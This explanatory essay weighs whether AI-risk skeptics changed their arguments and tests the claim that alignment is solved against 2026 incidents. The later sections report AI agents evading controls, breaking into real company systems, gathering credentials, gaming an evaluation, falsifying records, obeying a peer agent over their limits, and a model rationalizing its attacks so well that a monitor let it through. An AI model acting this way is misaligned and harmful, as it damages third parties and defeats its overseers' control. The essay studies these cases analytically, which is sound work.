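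Ng's latest remarks are slightly more cautious about how well AI works and more dismissive of extinction risk. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, he called such fears "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) notes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that his wording had barely changed in three years. He acknowledged cybersecurity risks and "practical engineering problems", according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. In October he told a conference in New Delhi that engineers had made airplanes safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that "we are now in the middle of that process with AI". NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that he also saw "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems".

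"In the middle of that process" is a weaker claim than "quite safe". Ng seems to have retreated from the boldest version of the already-solved argument to a more cautious one, that ordinary engineering will solve the problem. He had just seen AI agents misbehave, so this was the right direction to move. But he also called the idea of a company's technology wiping out humanity "ridiculous", because "technology just doesn't work that way". In 2015 he had allowed that some AI might turn evil in the distant future.

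His view of the real problem has changed too. In 2015 and 2017 it was unemployment, and in the second of those years he complained that talk of evil robots was covering up job losses. In late 2023 he thought the main doomsday risk worth more study was people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance with a bioweapon. By October 2026 he was listing both job loss and the end of the world among the fears that businesses had an incentive to hype. He hasn't contradicted himself, because AI could destroy jobs even if companies exaggerate how many. But a critic could fairly point out that he always treated some other problem as more urgent than losing control of AI, and that which problem it was kept changing.

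Ng's record on the four tests is mixed. He partly passes the first, because in 2015 he already doubted that the software he and others wrote could turn evil, although he had not yet argued that AI would learn what people want. In saying "closer than before", he concedes a little about timing, but this is far from admitting that "hundreds or thousands of years" was probably wrong. He asked the Senate to fund better estimates of catastrophic risks, which suggests some uncertainty. Yet his public confidence that AI will not wipe out humanity has, if anything, grown.

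Ng has done best on the fourth test when discussing bioweapons. He told the Senate to expect an early warning, because drug companies would be able to create many new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could create a dangerous organism. Whether or not he is right, anyone can watch for that warning. He offered no such sign for an AI takeover. He wrote that he could no more prove that AI won't kill everyone than that aliens won't pick up our radio signals and do so. He is right that nobody can prove a negative, but he could have described AI behavior that would make him raise his estimate of the risk.

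### Ng's estimate of one in ten million

The estimate Ng gave the Senate is useful because readers can see exactly which number they disagree with. He multiplied a 0.1 percent chance that an AI goes rogue within a century by a 1 percent chance that other AIs fail to stop it and a 1 percent chance that it gains the means to wipe out humanity. The result is one in ten million per century. At that rate, he calculated, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

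To get the probability that three things all happen, one has to multiply the chance of the first, the chance of the second if the first has happened, and the chance of the third if both have happened:

*P*(A and B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) × *P*(C given A and B).

Multiplying the chances of three events gives the chance that all three happen only if the events are independent, like three rolls of a die, and Ng's probably aren't. Companies train their leading AI systems in similar ways on similar text, so a flaw that made one go rogue might also affect the systems meant to catch it. An AI clever enough to fool its developers would also be unusually good at fooling other AIs and getting hold of weapons.

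A small shared flaw can make an enormous difference. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance that the standard training methods have a hidden fault that affects every leading system. If they do, suppose one system has a 40 percent chance of going rogue, the others then have a 50 percent chance of failing to stop it, and it then has a 50 percent chance of gaining the means to kill everyone. The chance of all this is

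0.002 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

That is two thousand times Ng's figure, yet someone who believed in this fault could still accept each of his three percentages separately. The fault takes up only 0.08 of the 0.1 percent that he allowed for an AI going rogue, and about a tenth of each of the other allowances. Three events can't all happen together more often than the rarest of them happens, so if Ng is right about the first step, the total risk by this route is at most one in a thousand.

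Ng may have meant his second and third figures to apply after an AI had gone rogue. In that case he was right to multiply them, but 1 percent is much harder to defend, because it would mean that when a leading AI turns against people and evades its developers, other AIs will catch it at least 99 times in 100. His reason was that companies, universities and society as a whole were getting better at identifying AI risks. The low estimate therefore depends partly on people continuing to do safety work, so a skeptic can't use it to show that the work is unnecessary.

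If companies release ten leading systems a year for a century, and the risk is spread evenly among them, Ng's 0.1 percent figure implies that each has only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue. Ng supported the figure by describing how the systems of 2023 behaved, but it also covers systems that nobody will design for decades. If he also expects AI eventually to match human intelligence, those later systems include the hardest cases.

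Ng's method, like many skeptical arguments, treats catastrophe as a single chain of events. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, as saying that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail. That is true of each scenario, but there may be many scenarios, and their probabilities add up. Ng acknowledged one gap, his assumption that the dangerous AI would be one of the world's best. He also left out several systems acting together, and any outcome in which people permanently lose control but survive. Carlsmith's 5 percent was for that broader kind of disaster, which explains part of the huge difference between his figure and Ng's.

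Ng, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, warned the Senate that people tend to overestimate very unlikely events once they picture them vividly. This bias may well inflate other people's estimates, but it gives no reason to trust a figure as low as one in ten million, because nobody has a record of forecasting such events. Ng called his calculation hypothetical and wanted a more rigorous one. His calculation is best read as a demonstration of a method by someone who already thought the risk "vanishingly small".

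### LeCun held both arguments throughout

LeCun's position has been much more stable. He made both arguments in his 2016 post and again at a press event in Paris in June 2023. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports him as saying that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, but that this would take many years and experts could be trusted to keep the machines safe.

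LeCun gave several reasons in Paris for thinking AI would be safe. He said people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. The machines would sit in data centers where people could turn them off, and nobody would build a system after realizing that it was unsafe. That last safeguard works only if people discover the danger before they finish building the system, and if everyone able to build it then decides not to. LeCun was confident of both, but a company that expects a rival to go ahead has a reason to convince itself that the system is safe.

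In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he discussed the future of AI with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. He again said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but thought this would take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He dismissed claims that a small team working in secret could get there within a few years. For at least ten years he had trained systems to predict what happens next in a video, hoping they would learn how the world works, and he admitted he was surprised that the same simple approach had succeeded mainly with text.

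LeCun's criticism of language models makes it hard to count him among those who think alignment is already solved. Developers improve these models by training them on good answers written by experts. LeCun told Manyika that some prompts will always fall outside this training, because there are infinitely many possible questions, and that a system that seemed brilliant then suddenly "looks totally stupid". He was talking about competence, but the same gap matters for safety, because a model that behaves well in the situations its developers covered may not behave well in others. His criticism is also consistent with what he told TIME in 2023, that engineers had not yet begun to solve AI safety.

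LeCun's preferred alternative is to build AI around a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how the world will change after a given action. A person would specify the state they want, and the system would search for a series of actions that leads there. This brings back an older worry, that the system could ignore whatever its objective leaves out, as the steelworks AI did. Pretraining on human text eased that worry for some researchers, but a system trained mainly on video might not learn what people care about.

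Manyika raised a similar question, pointing out that such a search needs an objective and that in science people often don't know what it should be. LeCun replied that a system should be curious. When it can't predict what an action will do, it should take the action and learn from the result, like babies who drop toys from a high chair to see whether they fall. His answer is a good explanation of how machines could make discoveries. But a powerful AI experimenting on the world could do much more damage than a baby with a toy, so somebody would still have to specify which experiments are off limits.

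LeCun told Manyika that even if AI systems became better than people at research, "we will still be their boss", as a professor directs a doctoral student. His reason was that people use these tools to help themselves. That explains why people would want to stay in charge, but not how they could if the systems had other aims. He now chairs a company named after Advanced Machine Intelligence, his term for the kind of AI he hopes to build, so he has an interest in persuading people that language models are not enough.

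LeCun passes the first test more clearly than Ng, because he had published both arguments by 2016. He did not need to admit that the distance argument had failed or to become less confident, since he still thinks human-level AI is some way off. His weakness is the fourth test. Events could refute the 2016 forecast of "at least a few decades", but "a few conceptual breakthroughs" could take two years or forty. If somebody builds a powerful AI that he thinks lacks the breakthroughs, he can say it isn't the kind he meant.

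### Sacks and Zuckerberg argued about other things

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* covered the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduced the text. Sacks was writing about predictions of rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI would improve itself so fast that it left every rival behind and became godlike. He was not declaring alignment solved. He saw the opposite of rapid takeoff happening, with the best models scoring similarly, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and different models becoming good at different things.

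Sacks had a point, because evidence against a sudden jump in AI progress should reassure people. Even Rohin Shah's optimism in 2019 depended on there being no such jump. But the case for precautions doesn't require a jump. None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions rapid takeoff, and several companies could each build misaligned AI at about the same speed. The evidence is also weaker than Sacks made it sound. Companies were still overtaking one another in 2025, which shows only that no takeoff had happened by then, and most people who fear one would have expected that anyway.

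Sacks also addressed control more directly, writing that AI models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives because people still had to prompt them, check their work and repeat the process. Like the too-distant argument, this reassures people by describing something AI cannot yet do, so it will no longer hold once AI can do it. He came closest to arguing from distance when he called artificial general intelligence "overhyped" in the same post. But one post can't establish that he changed his argument; that would also require an earlier statement in which he argued that the risk was too distant.

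He did better than many skeptics on the fourth test, because he told readers which development would worry him. He wrote that the situation "could change" and that a few companies might still come to control the market. His greatest fear was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control. That fear was about a concentration of power among people and had little to do with AI pursuing its own aims.

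Seth Baum listed Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, among the skeptics in 2018. By September 2026, Zuckerberg was saying that competition and legal liability gave AI companies enough incentive to build safe systems without a coordinated slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He was not claiming that the systems were already safe. His argument is close to Alexander Kruel's, that AI which misunderstands its users will fail in the market, but it also relies on legal liability.

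Both incentives are real for ordinary accidents. A company whose software deletes a customer's files will lose the customer and may have to pay damages. Liability does much less to prevent a disaster that causes more damage than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than it has, and it does nothing if nobody is left to sue. Competition also rewards companies for releasing a product first. Zuckerberg's argument works best for someone who already believes that failures will stay small, and LeCun's comparison with jet engines depends on the same assumption.

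Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made a related argument the same week, calling safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one". He added that companies could move quickly and pause when a system wasn't safe. A pause is a serious precaution, so he and people who want AI laws disagree largely about who should decide when to pause, a decision he and Zuckerberg want to leave to the companies.

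### People who became worried

David Dalrymple provides the clearest record of a skeptic who became worried. He was unconcerned early on but changed his mind after AlphaGo's victory, and he met the tests by naming the evidence and publicly retracting his earlier view. He has recently moved back toward optimism, but that doesn't weaken his record. Even if his latest view turns out to be wrong, someone who responds to news in both directions is easier to trust than someone who never changes their mind.

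Two of LeCun's closest colleagues, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also became alarmed. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so they had similar expertise and had watched the same progress. Taylor reports that in 2023 Bengio felt "lost" as he saw AI become a possible threat, while Hinton left Google so he could speak openly about the dangers. They had not necessarily been skeptics before, since they may have had no view on the matter. But their example makes it harder to say that the events of the early 2020s obviously favored LeCun's conclusion.

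LeCun wasn't necessarily the one reasoning badly. He disagreed with Bengio and Hinton about whether language models were a step toward human-level AI, and someone who thinks they aren't should learn less from their success. Experts who start from different beliefs can reasonably change their views by different amounts in response to the same evidence.

Some people have also moved toward skepticism. Yampolskiy mentions that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whom he counts among the skeptics, had been an early leader in AI safety, so a lack of interest in the subject is unlikely to explain his skepticism. Because people change their positions, lists of skeptics from 2015 and 2025 may have surprisingly few names in common.

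### The camp may have changed because its members did

The skeptics' usual argument could have changed even if few individuals switched arguments, because different people could have been making it. The "too distant" argument was certainly once common. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, expecting human-level AI in the first half of this century was a bold claim that had to be justified. One essay from 2016 used 8,500 words to argue for a better than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Opponents replied that there was no evidence AI would become very advanced in, say, the next 30 years, and that people should concentrate on present problems such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

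Toner thinks this was a sensible debate, because each side's advice followed from its forecast. The skeptics she describes were also a different group from the technology executives and investors who became prominent later. People who wanted to talk about biased software and bad jobs in 2018 usually wanted more regulation of AI companies, while Zuckerberg and Huang want to avoid a slowdown. Both groups have reasons to dismiss fears of an AI takeover, but a difference between their arguments doesn't show that either group moved the goalposts.

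Newcomers made the most detailed cases that alignment is easy. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had worked in AI safety, and Quintin Pope had won a prize for an essay on a scenario that alignment researchers fear. They came to their views through the research that Ng had thought premature. They disagreed with colleagues in their own field about how hard AI was to align, and they weren't replacing a failed argument that the risk was distant. Comparing Ng's 2015 remark with an article by Garriga-Alonso therefore shows a difference between two people, even though it can look like a change from "too distant" to "already solved".

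The skeptics whom journalists quote have changed too. In 2021 Yampolskiy complained that people were taking opinions on AI safety from professional atheists, web developers and psychologists. By September 2026, Asianet Newsable was quoting Ng alongside an investor famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, the heads of Nvidia and Meta, and President Trump, who called fears about AI "a hoax". Reporters choose whom to quote, so these examples aren't a full count of skeptics. But the change fits the expectation that more people with money or political power at stake would join the debate once AI became important to the economy.

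Catalogues of skeptical arguments help show how new the later argument is. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sorts about 35 objections into six groups. It lists "Too Far", "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI". It also lists many objections that belong with the argument for easy alignment, including that AI can be just a tool, that people can always turn it off or reprogram it, that a very capable AI won't make dumb mistakes, and that a superintelligence would be benevolent. Even Sacks's point has a precedent in "Soft Takeoff is more likely and so we will have Time to Prepare", although Sacks did not recommend preparing.

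Doubts about whether the technology was coming and whether it would be dangerous both date back at least to 2009, more than a decade before ChatGPT. That year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a panel of experts consider the long-term future of AI. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's conclusion that its members were generally skeptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and about a large-scale loss of control.

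Such catalogues can help date an argument, but they can't show how popular it was. An argument gets one line whether a thousand people make it or a single blogger does, so the share of entries about alignment doesn't measure the share of skeptics who make those arguments. Catalogues also can't show whether the people who once said "too far" later switched to another listed argument.

Surveys can measure how common an argument is, but most can't show whether individuals changed their minds. If 40 out of 100 skeptics switched from arguing that dangerous AI is distant to arguing that alignment is easy, the totals would be the same as if those 40 had become worried and 40 new skeptics who think alignment is easy had replaced them. A survey that draws a new sample each time, as AI Impacts has done with AI researchers, can't distinguish the two cases.

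Who counts as an expert also affects the result. A commenter on Toner's essay objected that forecasts had become shorter only "within people the author knows about in tech circles". The commenter had recently seen a room of computational physicists laugh when someone asked whether AI might soon do their jobs. They said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. Field's survey found a similar gap within AI, between academics and safety researchers. If one survey reaches more academics and the next reaches more people at AI companies, the too-distant argument will seem less common even if nobody has changed their mind.

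A panel that questions the same people repeatedly, like the one the Forecasting Research Institute runs, can solve the problem of changing membership. To settle this question, it would have to ask each person in every round how far off powerful AI is, how hard alignment is, and whether special precautions are needed. Researchers would then have to find the members who gave up the argument that powerful AI is too distant and see what each said next, because in an average, ten people who become more worried can cancel out ten who become less worried.

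Even those answers wouldn't show members' motives. A member who became confident about alignment after studying the evidence could give the same answers in the same years as one who became confident because she needed a new reason to oppose regulation. Panels also usually keep their members' answers anonymous, so the public can't use them to judge whether to trust a particular skeptic who testifies to the Senate.

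## Whether current AI systems show that alignment is solved

Whatever a skeptic's motives, the claim that existing methods already align AI can be tested against how AI systems behave. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of it. Leading models usually do what people want in ordinary use, and AI systems have started helping to correct the failures that researchers know how to measure. But in 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organizations' computers during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those organizations. These break-ins refute the strongest version of the already-solved argument. The more cautious version, that ordinary engineering will solve alignment, remains unresolved.

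### Good behavior in ordinary use

Skeptics understandably find leading chatbots reassuring. In everyday work, the chatbots usually work out what a vague request means, and they rarely show the destructive literal-mindedness that people feared in the 2010s. Developers' own test results mostly support this impression. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the company's tests of the model, describes it as broadly well aligned, "with low rates of undesirable behavior".

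Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported no new worrying alignment properties and repeated the company's judgment that its more capable Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". An optimist can reasonably cite these findings, though Anthropic is assessing its own products.

However, the ratings have become slightly less favorable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a similar qualification about Opus 5. This doesn't necessarily mean the models behave worse, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes by hugobowne, Anthropic described an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as the best aligned it had released and probably the riskiest. If a model fails half as often but each failure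 is ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as great.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The best experimental evidence for optimism is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether an AI system could do the work of the people who correct a model's bad behavior. Working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, they used Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher and picked ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

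For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on a small model that another developer released. A separate program scored the result, and the copies shared what they learned. They could not see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

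(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that rises from 60 percent to 90 has closed three quarters of the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, so a method that neglected one test could not score well.

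Claude found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best method for each failure also improved the model's score on a test not used in the search, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

That comparison favors Claude because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test and revise it, while Claude could test about 150. Choosing the best of 150 results also favors lucky scores. If all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present the result as a sign that Claude can supply promising ideas for people to refine.

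The study supports the engineering version of the skeptics' argument better than the claim that alignment is already solved. Chen and colleagues tested small models, chosen because they had plenty of room to improve, and the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. The fixes may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Scores on a standard test of this skill fell after all ten fixes, by around 10 points in half the cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten suggest a real decline. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that worries people most.

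Claude did much of the checking as well. One Claude model played the difficult user in open-ended tests and judged the answers. Another looked for cheating by the automated researchers and confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 proposed methods. Most were attempts to rerun the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none became the winning method. But Claude might not notice a fault that all Claude models share.

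### The Hugging Face incident

A month before that study appeared, OpenAI lost control of some of its models. It had reduced their usual safeguards to test how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, got around the controls on their communication and internet access. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

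OpenAI invited in two outside groups: METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

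The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. Within hours, agents found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. They then wrongly concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained this way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were obtained, so they gained nothing from the attack.

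This was the same failure as a coding system that rewrites its tests, on a much larger scale. It is also relevant to LeCun's argument that machines won't seek resources or influence unless somebody builds in that drive. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given the agents a drive to acquire these things; they did so because access and passwords were useful for passing the test, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. The theory's larger claim, that such behavior will grow until people permanently lose control, goes well beyond what happened in July.

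A few agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go. OpenAI concluded that its models don't reliably distrust instructions from other agents. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Tests of one agent at a time may therefore make a model look better aligned than it will be in a group.

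Skeptics can point out that OpenAI had removed protections its customers would have had. OpenAI later ran a similar test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise its systems could become over a hundred times rarer. It also says its tools for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, if it had been using them in the original test.

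These are good reasons to think that developers can prevent similar incidents. But they are poor evidence for a skeptic who wants no special precautions, because the instructions and monitoring are precautions. A hundredfold reduction also leaves many failures if the original rate is high. A 50 percent rate would fall to 0.5 percent, or five failures per thousand attempts.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed those reassuring figures. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at the company, but the scope they had agreed did not include how well its safeguards worked. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, though it says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. OpenAI's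 record is also a reason not to rely on its vigilance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble.

### Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's canceled release

On July 30, six days after publishing the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during security tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In the tests, Claude was asked to attack a fictional company and told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left it connected.

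In its alignment assessment of these incidents, Anthropic is most worried about a model called Mythos 5. The model published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that everything around it was a simulation, in which case its actions would not have been wrong.

Anthropic tested how sincere that belief was by showing each piece of information the model had received during the incident, by itself, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of these items had probably come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. It could read the evidence correctly, but failed to do so while pursuing a plan that depended on misreading it.

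The researchers also restarted the model from a point just before it committed to the attack. When they added evidence that the target was real, the model acknowledged that possibility 88 percent of the time, up from 11 percent, but went ahead about as often as before. It avoided that route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Psychologists would call the first motivated reasoning in a person.

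Other models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it was attacking as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model was much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

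The estimated rate of this behavior depends on which cases are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents, which together involved seven test runs, or about one run in 69 million. But when researchers recreated the kind of situation Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Both figures can be right, because models had the opportunity to do that much harm in few of the 481 million records. Optimists who cite low rates of misbehavior in ordinary use are therefore mostly counting cases in which the model had no such opportunity.

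The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in about 30 percent of the recreated situations. This is a large improvement in a short time, and it supports skeptics who expect engineers to learn from failures. Anthropic warns that the result may not carry over to real systems, since the recreations were simulations and the models' outputs identified them as such before any harmful action. It also admits that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The "very low" risk ratings came from the same company and the same period, so they deserve less weight than they seemed to in July.

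According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI in September shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. The tests worked as they should, since they revealed the problem before the model reached customers. But OpenAI had spent two months trying to correct this kind of behavior, and it still could not rely on its newest model. Withholding a finished product is expensive, and a company that thought alignment was solved would have no reason to take that precaution.

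### How three claims from late 2025 fared

Garriga-Alonso was optimistic in late 2025 in large part because he thought reward hacking was shrinking with each new release, models' written reasoning was mostly honest, and more training was making models more obedient. He invited readers to send him evidence against his view, and some emerged in 2026.

His claim about reward hacking holds up best for the products most people use. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, which often accompanies cheating, had generally decreased across its released models. The evidence from unreleased models is worse. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations", and the company says the hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable. Elaborate cheating became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the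 model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Cheating may therefore have become rarer for most users while its worst cases became much more serious.

A model's reasoning can be honest in the sense that it openly describes misconduct, even if the model also tries to falsify records of its actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about cheating and exceeding their instructions, which is why OpenAI thinks its monitors would have caught them. In a summary of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They did look for ways to fool the scoring program by falsifying records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries. METR saw only small-scale falsifications, which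 Greenblatt describes as tests that were easy to notice.

Mythos 5 is a harder case for the optimists. In July, Anthropic relied on the model's written reasoning to report that it had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now says that reasoning alone did not justify such strong claims. When researchers paused the model and asked about real-world harm, it admitted the possibility 13 percent of the time. This rose to 27 percent when they said that nobody overseeing the test would read the answer. When it admitted a risk and they asked why it was continuing, it usually switched to denying any risk. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent of these cases.

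Garriga-Alonso had written that models admit to reward hacking when asked and say it is wrong. That was often true of the models he knew, but Mythos 5 didn't behave that way. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, so it may have been sincere, as self-deceiving people are. Even so, misleading reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on reading it to catch misbehavior. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitoring systems on the incident, the system let Mythos 5 through because it accepted the argument that the target was simulated.

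The claim that more training makes models more obedient has held up worst, at least in the general form Garriga-Alonso gave it. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents rose during the same training run as the elaborate cheating, and that training had reinforced the cheating. At Anthropic, however, biased reasoning did not increase during training, and it fell when the company added more exercises that taught good behavior. The outcome evidently depends on what the training rewards. A developer who rewards a model only for finishing its task may teach it to finish by any available means, and more of that training won't help.

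Another experiment qualifies Garriga-Alonso's evidence that models obey emphatic instructions, a test in which strong discouragement cut misconduct to nearly zero. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave all other systems alone, it stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more steps since then. The runs in which the incidents occurred lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start would have had to hold for far longer than three steps.

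The evidence did not overturn Garriga-Alonso's broader view. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and neither company reported an agent that was planning to take over the world. Someone who shared his view could keep that part of it and still be less confident than before, because all three observations that supported it now need exceptions.

### Whether today's success will carry over to stronger models

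Even perfect behavior by today's models would not settle the main disagreement, which is whether alignment will hold for systems smarter than humans. Jan Leike has warned that alignment has so far been "on easy mode". Developers can correct a model when people notice its mistakes, so they have mostly succeeded where people could check the work. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that once models are far beyond human ability, "lots of stuff starts breaking down".

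Dario Amodei gives a reason to expect trouble at that point in particular. A system weaker than its overseers has few ways to hide what it does, but it has far more options once it is stronger than they are. If he is right, a long record of good behavior before that point would be weak evidence of how the system will behave afterward.

Optimists answer that people won't have to check the strongest models alone. Garriga-Alonso proposed to "use aligned model X to help supervise and align X+1", and then to repeat the process. Each model would need to understand only a successor slightly more capable than itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) considers whether language models can help align themselves fast enough to keep up with their growing abilities.

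Chen and colleagues tried one such step. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index of general ability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one raised the early model's score on an alignment test to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's own training, scored 72 percent.

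This is encouraging, because a weaker model did most of what a leading company's alignment staff had done, and it needed only about 2,400 training examples. It was a very small step, though, and people could still understand both models' work. The optimists' plan requires many such steps, including some that no person can check. Suppose that each has a 95 percent chance of success, that failures go unnoticed, and that a misaligned model can't be trusted to align the next. The chance that ten steps in a row all succeed is

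0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 percent.

If people catch and repair four out of every five failures, the chance of an uncorrected failure at each step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance that all ten steps succeed rises to about 90 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the dispute depends on how reliably people can catch failures. Optimists expect people and their AI assistants to keep catching most of them, while Leike and Hubinger think nobody has yet shown that this is possible with systems smarter than people.

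Greenblatt says that basic methods of using AI to help people oversee other AI have worked better than he expected. But the investigations of 2026 showed how much people already depend on AI to find out what other AI has done. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Anthropic used an automated search to look for incidents in July, but the search missed the batch of records in which the company later found the fourth incident. In both cases, a person could have understood any single record, but there were too many to read them all.

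Alignment research may also be harder to automate than other work. Chen and colleagues chose failures that they could score quickly, and they say their results may not extend to problems that have no reliable test. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because developers get faster feedback on capability.

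The worst failures of 2026 came in computer security, where models could find flaws that nobody had known about. This is suggestive, and pessimists can see it as an early example of what happens when AI becomes more capable than its overseers. But developers had also told these models to attack things and had removed some of their safeguards, so the failures may be due more to how the models were set up than to their skill. Equally severe failures in a field where models are highly capable but have harmless instructions would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists.

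People who think alignment is solvable don't necessarily expect companies to solve it. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell has said that safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the standards people accept for nuclear reactors. Greenblatt has written that political will, international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 percent. On his view, the risk depends greatly on how hard people try, so a forecast that things will go well can't justify trying less.

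### How skeptics responded to the incidents

Among prominent skeptics, Andrew Ng came closest to lowering his confidence, but only about present systems. He remained just as dismissive of the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

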